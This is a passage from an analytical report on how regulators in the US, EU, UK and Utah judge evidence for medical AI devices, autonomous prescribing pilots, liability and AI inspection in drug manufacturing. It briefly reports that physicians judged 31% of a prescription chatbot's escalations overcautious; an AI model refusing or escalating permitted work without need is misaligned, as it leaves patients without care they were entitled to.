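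The agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, such as a delayed visit to a specialist or no care at all. This is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to delegate, as the example of the six-week queue showed. But a developer could abuse it by describing the alternative as no care when the patient could have seen a nurse that afternoon, so regulators would need evidence of what patients do without the device.

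When a device advises clinicians, a study may evaluate the clinician and the software together. The X-ray experiment described earlier supports this approach, because radiologists' average accuracy did not change when they used software that outperformed most of them.

### The model inside the device

Many generative devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company built. The device's maker may know little about how the model was trained and may not hear of every update. The FDA proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, through which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission.

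According to Innolitics, the FDA would want to see the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for subgroups, safeguards, and commitments to give notice of updates. Filing this information wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to test its own product.

Such a file would address the secrecy of these models but not their complexity. An FDA reviewer could learn that a public benchmark was in the training data and discount the device's score on it, but she still couldn't trace why the device gave a particular patient a particular answer. Model developers may also decline to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose".

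### Whether monitoring could replace some of the evidence

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if manufacturers monitor the device more closely afterwards. It suggests repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. Software might do some of the monitoring, but then someone would have to evaluate that software too.

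Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. It says a study before approval covers one version and one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company before the first sale, and can't reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The firm is paid to help companies through FDA review, and it says openly that the change would save its clients money, but its point about unforeseen failures is still good.

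The drawback of checking a device after release is that patients are exposed to its errors first. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations a month with a device, and 0.1% end in harmful advice. Clinicians review a random 300 each month and recognise harmful advice whenever they see it. The first month's sample has a 74% chance of containing none. The clinicians need ten months to reach a 95% chance of having found at least one case, and by then about 1,000 conversations have ended in harmful advice. Testing 3,000 cases before release would have given the same chance of finding one without exposing any patients, provided the cases resembled real use.

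That proviso is the best argument for monitoring, because a sample of real conversations necessarily resembles real use. The trade makes sense where a wrong answer does little harm and reviewers can recognise it, but much less sense for an autonomous stroke treatment or a scan model whose missed tumours stay hidden for years.

### What the comments asked for

*GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that more than 500 comments came in, with widely varying advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports using the two axes to plan risk controls and evidence, but doesn't want a device's place on the grid to determine its legal class or its route to market. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, since manufacturers could otherwise describe similar devices differently.

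It also warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If a small change in wording moved a device into a far more demanding category, developers would design devices to avoid that category rather than to reduce risk. It also objects to treating software as riskier simply because a patient uses it. A tool that prepares questions for a later appointment poses less risk than one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

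The Chamber's main objection to the examination model is that "competency" suggests a general ability that software may not have. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. This is a sound objection to borrowing the logic of a medical exam, because the text-only model that outscored radiologists on X-ray questions could not read X-rays. However, testing a list of tasks could miss how the device responds when a patient raises something that isn't on the list. The FDA's plan to choose elements by intended use already partly matches the Chamber's position.

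Some of these proposals may require new law. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says that the proposals for testing before approval fit existing processes but that the monitoring proposals may require new powers. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, which would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and would define which AI products it oversees. Cassidy is taking comments until December 1.

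### Europe and Britain

European device law has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and is placed in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in class IIa or above. The manufacturer must produce a clinical evaluation showing that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

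The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that a notified body must assess. Providers must give hospitals enough information to interpret the output and must state the system's accuracy. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the act mentions automation bias in particular. A hospital could use the information to ask whether the accuracy figure came from patients like its own.

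The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on July 27. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists directly, such as emergency triage of patients, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They may change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the act's requirements to medical devices mainly through device law.

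Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026, but they don't bind developers, who must meet the existing device rules until ministers or the regulator change them.

### Reasons, results and numbers

US and European regulators ask for some transparency, mostly about a system's purpose, data and test results. They don't require manufacturers to explain how a neural network reached each answer.

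| Rule | What users must be able to learn | What the system must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | The basis of a recommendation, in enough detail to review it | No standard that the FDA checks before sale |
| US 510(k) | Intended use and instructions | Safety and effectiveness at least equal to the predicate's |
| US De Novo | The same, plus anything the special controls add | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
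| EU device law | Intended purpose, limits and remaining risks | Benefits that outweigh the risks, with clinical evidence |
| EU AI Act, once in force for devices | How to interpret and oversee the output, and its stated accuracy | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness |

None of these general rules sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases. This is reasonable, because the acceptable error rate depends on the disease and on the care patients would otherwise get. The manufacturer therefore proposes the numbers in its own plan, and the regulator or notified body then decides whether they are strict enough. The two Utah pilots, covered in the next section, did set explicit numbers of cases for review.

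## What has been required where no clinician approves each decision?

Eight years before its discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA authorised a diagnostic system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician. A European manufacturer has since gained approval for software that reports some chest X-rays on its own. Utah has begun two pilots in which software may eventually prescribe drugs without a doctor's prior approval.

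| System | Decision handed over | Main limits | Does a clinician approve each output first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, US, 2018 | Whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | Adults with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease | No |
| ChestLink, Europe, 2022 | Whether to report a chest X-ray as normal | Only X-rays that the software rates as clearly normal | No, after a supervised start |
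| Doctronic, Utah, January 2026 | Whether to renew a prescription | Listed drugs, no change of dose | Yes, as of October 2026 |
| Nolla, Utah, October 2026 | Which acne treatment to start | Eight drugs applied to the skin | Yes, for the first 100 patients |

### Eye screening in a primary care clinic

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight, but many patients skip the regular eye exams that doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, staff at a primary care clinic photograph both retinas. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are unreadable, the patient also goes to a specialist.

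Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed a retina operated the camera after four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with its intended users. An independent reading centre determined the reference standard from more detailed images.

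According to the FDA, 198 of the 819 people with complete results had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them (87.4%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The published paper gives slightly different rates, 87.2% and 90.7%. Both pairs exceed the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

The system missed one in eight of the 198 patients who had the disease, and with so few patients its true sensitivity could be as low as about 82%. This is less worrying than it would be in a one-time test, because the disease usually advances slowly and patients return a year later. Most of those missed therefore get another chance at detection, although the software may miss the disease in the same eye twice. A false alarm leads to an eye exam that doctors recommend anyway.

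Later research showed that the system gets more people examined. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous exam during their clinic visit or to the usual referral. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% in the second. The trial did not measure how much sight the exams saved, which would take much longer to find out.

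One product's success is weak evidence about others of the same kind. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven eye-screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. The companies took part anonymously, so a clinic can't use the results to choose between products.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. It writes reports only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then uses it under supervision, and only after that lets it issue reports without a clinician's review.

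In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested autonomous reporting on stored chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It could have reported 120 of the 429 normal ones by itself, or 8% of the total workload.

The software would have automatically reported 130 X-rays as normal, including the ten abnormal ones it missed, so about one in 13 of those reports would have been wrong. But these were hospital patients, and 72% of their X-rays were abnormal. In a clinic where only 20% were abnormal, the same error rates would make fewer than one automatic report in 100 wrong, and the software would report almost a quarter of all X-rays as normal.

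The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of only 72%, but the comparison favors the software because radiologists had to decide on every X-ray, while the software could leave difficult ones undecided. A missed abnormality is also harder to correct with X-rays than in eye screening, because nobody schedules a second X-ray for a patient with a normal report.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

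Utah lets companies apply for a temporary exemption from state rules that hinder an AI product. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, which makes a medical chatbot. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title, and the service opened in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the details against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise the chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, alter a dose or renew a controlled substance.

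The software must escalate complicated or contradictory cases to a human, patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see when an AI system issued a prescription renewal and can refer it to a physician.

The signed list covers about 190 drugs, and their risks vary widely. It includes vitamin D and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. A missed interaction would matter much more with the last three.

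The agreement and the later acne pilot both withdraw physicians in stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the pilot's stages.

| Stage | Prescription renewals | Acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
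| Review of a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Even with a perfect first stage, the upper bounds calculated earlier would still be 1.2% for renewals and 3% for acne prescriptions. The renewal agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't set the level of agreement needed to move to the next stage. Utah officials therefore have to decide what counts as failure after seeing the results, whereas the eye-screening trial had its targets set in advance.

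Once review happens after the decision, its value depends on its speed. A week's delay matters little for an acne cream, but a patient whose blood thinner interacts with a new drug could bleed within days. The renewal agreement sets no deadline for the reviewer in the second stage.

### Has the renewal pilot become autonomous?

Reports conflict on how autonomous Utah's prescription chatbot is. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the state lets the chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* also describes the system as autonomous, but only after the first 250 renewals.

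About three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that the pilot was still in its first phase and that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still placed it in phase one. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said that physicians still had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

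The state has permitted autonomous renewal, but as of October 2026 Doctronic had not begun it. The confusion most likely arose because some reports described the later stages of the agreement as current practice. No results so far come from renewals issued without review.

### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's published figures. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

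According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the first physician's figure of 91%, because nobody rechecked the renewals she had accepted, including any where she had wrongly agreed with the software.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. If it consisted of 250 cases, for example, the software would have recommended about 180 renewals, and both physicians would have questioned about five of them. That result is compatible with a true rate of questioned renewals of nearly 6%. A questioned renewal isn't necessarily harmful, however. The state's page reports no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to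 misuse the system found weaknesses, which the state considers unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state has since started an independent review of the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* reports that it brought in third-party evaluators in October.

At the launch, Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal, attached to the agreement, that figure comes from a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study did not test prescription renewal, so the 91% from the pilot is more relevant, even though it also comes from the company's physicians.

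Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, because physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the system in use would then differ from the one the physicians reviewed. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, which doesn't require the company to repeat the first stage after an update.

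### Starting a new treatment for acne

Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions in Utah on October 5, 2026. According to HealthDay, patients scan their face with a phone and enter a medical history, then the app scores the acne and picks one of eight drugs. Origo reports that the service is only for adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne.

Nolla's software has to decide more than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already diagnosed the problem or chosen the drug. The drugs are creams and gels, though, and Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. He has a point about patients who are given the right drug. But if the software mistakes another skin disease for acne, the delay in treating that disease causes the harm, however mild the cream is.

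Nolla met with the state's medical licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. This is better than having only the company's own physicians judge its software. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots that Utah approved at the same time, one from August AI for refills and one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy. According to HealthDay, both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This is better than requiring only a fixed number of patients, because a company can't reduce oversight simply by reaching that number.

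### Objections to renewal without a doctor

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a prescription renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for new interactions. The state kept the pilot but later dropped two drugs from the list.

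Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen raised further objections in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Technology Networks, they doubt that the pilot's faster renewals address the main reasons patients stop taking their medicine, which include cost, side effects, complicated regimens and poor understanding of the treatment. They also warn that patients' health changes, and that the system would be dangerous for drugs that need doses tailored to each patient.

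Their legal objections concern federal law, which Utah can't waive. If the software is a medical device, it would normally need FDA review before use, even in a pilot, and it doesn't appear to have had one. Federal law also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise refills, and Gerke takes this to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI systems to qualify under certain conditions, which suggests they don't already qualify. For now, the question may not reach a court, because the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

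Patients who no longer see a doctor for prescription renewals miss an opportunity for preventive care, as the health law scholar Michelle Mello points out in a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A chatbot could renew a patient's blood pressure tablets correctly for years while their bowel cancer screening lapsed, and its error rate would not include the missed screening.

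### Patients who would otherwise wait

The pilot's defenders reply that many patients can't get timely care from a doctor. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot wouldn't always replace the careful reassessment that the licensing board describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) similarly compared the chatbot's information with what prescribers usually have when they renew, as part of considering whether to require access to patients' health records.

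This is a serious argument, but the company overstates it. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. But his examples of that difficulty include patients who can't afford the drug, and a renewal won't help them. According to its proposal, Doctronic also already offers $39 video visits with more than 100 physicians in Utah, so patients who can pay that could see a doctor by video instead of using automatic renewal.

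The strength of the argument depends on how many users would have run out of medicine without the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap in treatment seriously harms one patient in 500, that the software wrongly renews 1% more prescriptions than doctors would, and that one in 100 of those errors causes serious harm.

| Users who would otherwise have had a gap | Serious harms prevented per 10,000 users | Serious harms caused |
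|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 |

The same software helps patients in the first case and hurts them in the last. Utah could find out which case applies by asking users when they last saw a prescriber and checking pharmacy records for gaps. Utah says on its status page there isn't yet robust evidence of benefit, because the pilot measures most outcomes in later phases. In eye screening, by contrast, the ACCESS trial tested the claim about access directly, with a comparison group.

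### Who answers for an error

The exemption protects Doctronic and its clinicians from the state's licensing division, but the agreement preserves every legal remedy for anyone the software harms and requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the state offices involved. The division also promises not to discipline a clinician whose name appears on a renewal and who relied on the software without dealing with the patient. Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them.

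In a US malpractice case, the patient has to show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and caused an injury as a result. A clinician who never saw the request could argue that they had no relationship with the patient. The patient could answer that putting your name on a prescription you haven't read is itself below the standard. Courts have rarely had to decide such a case.

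The patient could also sue the company over a defective product. US courts have not consistently treated software as a product, and in many states the patient must show that a safer design was available. Tests showing that another version catches the same drug interaction could be enough, without an explanation of the model's reasoning. Doctronic doesn't have the FDA premarket approval that shields a device's manufacturer from many claims under state law.

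Drug manufacturers have their own defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. It usually lets them meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who is supposed to pass the warning on. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the doctrine works differently when AI advises the patient directly than when it supports a clinician. If no doctor reads the warning, the reason for sending it only to the doctor no longer applies.

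In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. An injured patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can also presume whichever of these the patient has shown to be likely. These rules could help people harmed by opaque systems the most. They apply to manufacturers, while national law still governs claims against doctors.

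A screening system can give a wrong answer without being legally defective. If it catches 87% of cases, as its maker stated, it will miss some patients while working as described. To prove a defect, a patient it missed would have to show that the system was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, for instance because it did much worse with older cameras and the manufacturer hadn't said so.

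### Whether liability can make up for thin evidence

Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) treats liability as completing the pilot's safeguards and says that companies such as Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance covering the AI's clinical outputs. Doctronic told Fortune that it has such a policy, but the agreement doesn't require one. TechTarget reports that Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' errors and insure against it.

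Liability gives a company too little incentive to test its software properly, because the company pays for harm only when a patient notices the error, sues and wins. Suppose an injury costs $1 million and one injured patient in ten wins compensation. The company then expects to pay $100,000 per injury, so it would not spend $300,000 on a test that prevents one, even though the test would save patients $1 million. A small company can also go bankrupt before it has paid. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, and an insurer might require more testing than the state does, but the insurer would have to price a new kind of risk from the same few hundred cases.

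Liability works best for errors that patients can see and trace, such as a severe rash from a cream they started last week. It helps much less when software wrongly reports a chest X-ray as normal, because the patient may never learn that no radiologist looked at it.

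## What must be shown before a model may decide on the quality of a medicine in production?

Medicine regulators rely on good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, not lawsuits, to keep production safe. Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its production methods work before it sells the products. According to Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), the US and EU rules don't specifically address AI but are flexible enough to cover it, and a manufacturer must justify a model as it would any other control.

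### Why testing a finished batch isn't enough

Suppose a manufacturer fills 100,000 vials and 100 of them contain bacteria. A sterility test uses up the vial, so technicians test only 20. The chance that all 20 are clean and the batch passes is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98%. For a 95% chance of catching the problem, the technicians would have to destroy about 3,000 vials. Testing samples can expose a very bad batch, but it can't establish the quality of the vials that nobody opened.

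Manufacturers therefore validate the process as well. They work out which settings affect the product, such as the temperature and duration of sterilisation, and what range of settings keeps the product good. They then make full-size batches with the real equipment and staff and compare the results with limits they chose beforehand. In routine production they keep collecting data to see whether the process is shifting. As long as it stays within its range, the unopened vials should resemble the ones that technicians tested. This argument depends on good records. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* describes a case in which the FDA told a maker of drug ingredients that it couldn't monitor variation within and between batches without suitable batch records.

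An opaque model is hard to fit into this scheme. An engineer knows why heat kills bacteria and can predict what will happen if a steriliser runs two degrees too cool. Nobody can predict in the same way how an inspection network will respond to a slightly dimmer lamp, so the manufacturer has to test it.

How much testing is reasonable depends on what the model controls. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the international drug industry group IFPMA, gives the example of a digital twin, which models a production process and might predict the yield of an antibody. A manufacturer can use the twin only to schedule production runs, or let it help control the process, in which case a wrong prediction could spoil the product.

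Visual inspection avoids the sampling problem, because cameras can examine every vial without destroying any. IFPMA notes that some jurisdictions require inspection of every filled injectable. Conventional inspection programs often reject many sound vials. IFPMA says neural networks can reject fewer, though it gives no figures. Inspecting every vial protects patients only if the inspection finds the defects, so the manufacturer has to validate the inspection too.

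### Setting the pass mark

The EU's draft Annex 22 contains the most detailed rules for this. European inspectors decided to write a separate annex on AI while revising Annex 11, which covers computerised systems, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The draft covers "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a neural network that replaces the people who check vials of clear liquid for particles.

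The manufacturer starts by describing the model's intended use, including all the common and rare variations in its inputs. On a vial line, these might include air bubbles that look like particles, scratches on the glass, and different fill levels. The manufacturer then divides the vials into subgroups where relevant, for example by type of defect or by production line. A process expert is responsible for the description and has to approve it before acceptance testing starts.

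Under a clause headed "No decrease", the acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well its inspectors perform. It can measure this by mixing vials with known defects into the ones they inspect, a method the next section covers. The table shows a possible test with invented figures.

| Test vials | Inspectors' record | Pass mark for the model |
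|---|---|---|
| 100 with dark rubber particles | Reject 95% | Misses at most 1 |
| 100 with glass fragments | Reject 90% | Misses at most 4 |
| 100 with fibres | Reject 80% | Misses at most 13 |
| 1,000 sound vials | Wrongly reject 2% | Wrongly rejects at most 12 |

A model no better than the inspectors would have less than a 5% chance of meeting any one of these marks. A model with a true miss rate of 3% on glass fragments would pass that test 82% of the time. PIC/S asks for test sets large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but doesn't specify a level, so the manufacturer chose the 95% used here. If the manufacturer required the model to reject only 90 of the 100 glass vials, a model with a true miss rate of 15% would pass about 10% of the time.

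The inspectors' detection rate is uncertain too. If they caught 90 of 100 defective glass vials in their own test, their true rate could be as high as 95%, and a model held to 90% might perform worse than they do. The manufacturer should test its inspectors on at least as many vials as it uses to test the model.

The no-decrease clause is stricter than the non-inferiority trials described earlier, which allow a small loss of accuracy in exchange for faster patient care. The stricter standard is reasonable here because most of the benefit of a faster line goes to the manufacturer. The clause is less clear about a model that finds more glass than the inspectors but fewer fibres. The manufacturer may set different criteria for different subgroups, but the draft gives no method for weighing a gain in one subgroup against a loss in another.

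### Choosing and guarding the test vials

Under the draft, the test data should cover every subgroup and both common and rare variations. Someone also has to verify the labels, for example through several experts or a laboratory test. For the vials, technicians could confirm each particle under a microscope. The manufacturer has to justify leaving out any data, and PIC/S advises against using generative AI to create test pictures or labels. A generator trained on familiar particles would probably produce more like them, so the test data would still lack the dangerous ones, which nobody has photographed yet.

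The developers also mustn't have seen the test data. The draft requires the test photographs to show different vials from those in the training set, unless the features are independent. In new photographs of the same vials, a network could recognise a scratch on the glass instead of the particle inside. The manufacturer should record when and how many times it has used each set of test data, because repeated use makes a pass less convincing. Someone who may have had access to the test data should help train the model only if no other arrangement is possible, and then only alongside a colleague who hasn't had access.

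Before the test, the manufacturer approves a plan that sets out the metrics, the pass marks and every step. It has to investigate and justify any departure from the plan, and it keeps the results, the data and, where relevant, the vials themselves. An inspector who doubts a result two years later could then send the same vials past the camera again.

### What the features and scores add

During testing, the software should record which features contributed to a decision, where applicable with tools such as heat maps. Before anyone approves the results, a reviewer checks, in proportion to the risk, whether those features are relevant. Suppose the laboratory made defective vials for training by adding particles by hand and closing the vials with caps from another supplier. The network could pass the test by recognising the caps. A heat map that highlighted the cap instead of the liquid would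 reveal this, and technicians could confirm it by putting the same caps on particle-free vials.

This is a sensible use of tools that, as an earlier section explained, can't show why a feature mattered. IFPMA suggests that manufacturers may need only "interpretability", its term for knowing what an output means in context, rather than why the model produced it. Interpretability may be enough to act on a rejection, but it wouldn't have revealed the caps.

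The draft also calls for a record of the model's confidence in each answer, where applicable, and for a threshold below which it might return "undecided". The plan then has to specify how undecided vials count. If the model rejects 80 of the 100 glass vials and leaves 20 undecided, an inspector who catches 90% of those 20 still lets two through. Those two should count as misses, even though the model itself missed none, because they would reach patients.

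### Once the line is running

Under the draft, any change to the model, the surrounding system or the vials themselves requires a documented assessment of whether to test again. The manufacturer also has to detect unauthorised changes, and to monitor both the model's performance and whether its inputs still match the intended use. (A later section covers how to detect drift.)

The draft allows less testing of a model that only advises a person, but the operator's training and consistency then need monitoring, as in any manual process. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari, calls this a trade and says the monitoring is harder than the testing, because most teams have far more practice in testing software. The trade is fairer than the US exemption for medical software that a clinician can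 review, which doesn't require measuring how often clinicians catch an error. But the trade works only if the manufacturer measures how well the operator performs on cases where the model is wrong.

### Does it help if a model repeats itself?

The PIC/S draft limits critical uses to models that are static and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. The draft doesn't explain why, but one practical advantage is that an investigator can rerun the stored picture after a complaint and should get the original decision. If the decision differs, something in the system has changed.

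But a repeatable model can be wrong every time. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations, the incidents in which production departs from its instructions. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that makes sterile products, and was then also used at a packaging site. It looked for words such as "sterile", and when it didn't find them, it rated the incident as low or at most medium risk. Quality staff approved each rating because each looked reasonable. Some of these incidents should have been rated high risk, but the pattern became visible only when a periodic review compared several months of ratings by site.

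The tool's error was easier to find because it was consistent, which made the ratings for one site stand out. Consistency did not prevent the error, but the draft's requirement for test data from every relevant site would have. That requirement would apply equally to a model with variable outputs.

Variable outputs can be an advantage. Suppose two models each miss 10% of vials with glass fragments. The first misses the same vials on every run, while the second has an independent 10% chance of missing each such vial on each run. If the manufacturer runs the second model three times on each picture and rejects every vial that it flags at least once, the miss rate falls to 0.1%, though it also rejects more good vials. Running the first model three times would not lower its miss rate. Real models with variable outputs usually also make some errors on every run, so the gain would be smaller.

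Identical inputs are also rare on a real production line. If a vial containing a particle passes the camera twice, the two pictures differ because the particle has moved. Even a deterministic network can therefore accept the vial once and reject it the next time.

Large language models normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can make the output much more repeatable by having the model always choose the likeliest word, but that wouldn't make it suitable for a critical decision. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points to three problems that even a perfectly repeatable language model would have. Nobody outside the developer knows what the model was trained on, so a manufacturer can't prove that its test data were new to the model. The model generates its explanations after the fact, and the probabilities it assigns to words don't measure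 whether a statement is true. These problems are better grounds for excluding language models from critical decisions than variable output is.

The case against models that keep learning during use is stronger, because each update replaces the model that passed the test. Manufacturers lose little under the ban, because they can retrain a copy on new vials, test it, and install it under change control, so the model in use is always static. IFPMA says most manufacturing applications already use locked algorithms. It hopes companies will eventually be able to agree with regulators in advance on performance criteria for a model that updates itself. Such a plan would work if every update had to meet the criteria before it took effect, but the manufacturer would then still be running a series of static models.

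### The objections and the workshop

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, objected to the exclusion of self-adapting and generative models and wanted regulators to set expectations for them instead. It suggested metrics suited to such models, including the Brier score, which penalises confident wrong predictions.

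ISPE also objected that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical, although risk comes in degrees, and that it doesn't define a "direct impact" on quality. This is a fair criticism. Software that suggests when to clean a filling machine affects quality, but a company couldn't tell from the draft whether that effect is direct. It could apply the whole annex out of excessive caution or carelessly apply none of it.

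Other requests would have weakened the draft. ISPE accepted that test data must be independent but wanted to cut much of the detail on how to ensure it, because the steps may be hard to apply. But without the rule on separate physical vials and the log of how often each set was used, an inspector would have little besides the manufacturer's word that the test was fair. The society also wanted the level of human review of a model's outputs to depend on risk, with automatic monitoring to flag anomalies. Unless programmed to compare sites, such monitoring could miss a tool like the one Bhandari's client had, whose individual ratings were all plausible.

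In response to the comments, EMA organised a workshop on generative AI for June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop questions, many of which concern guardrails, the controls that block or flag a model's bad outputs. The agency asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

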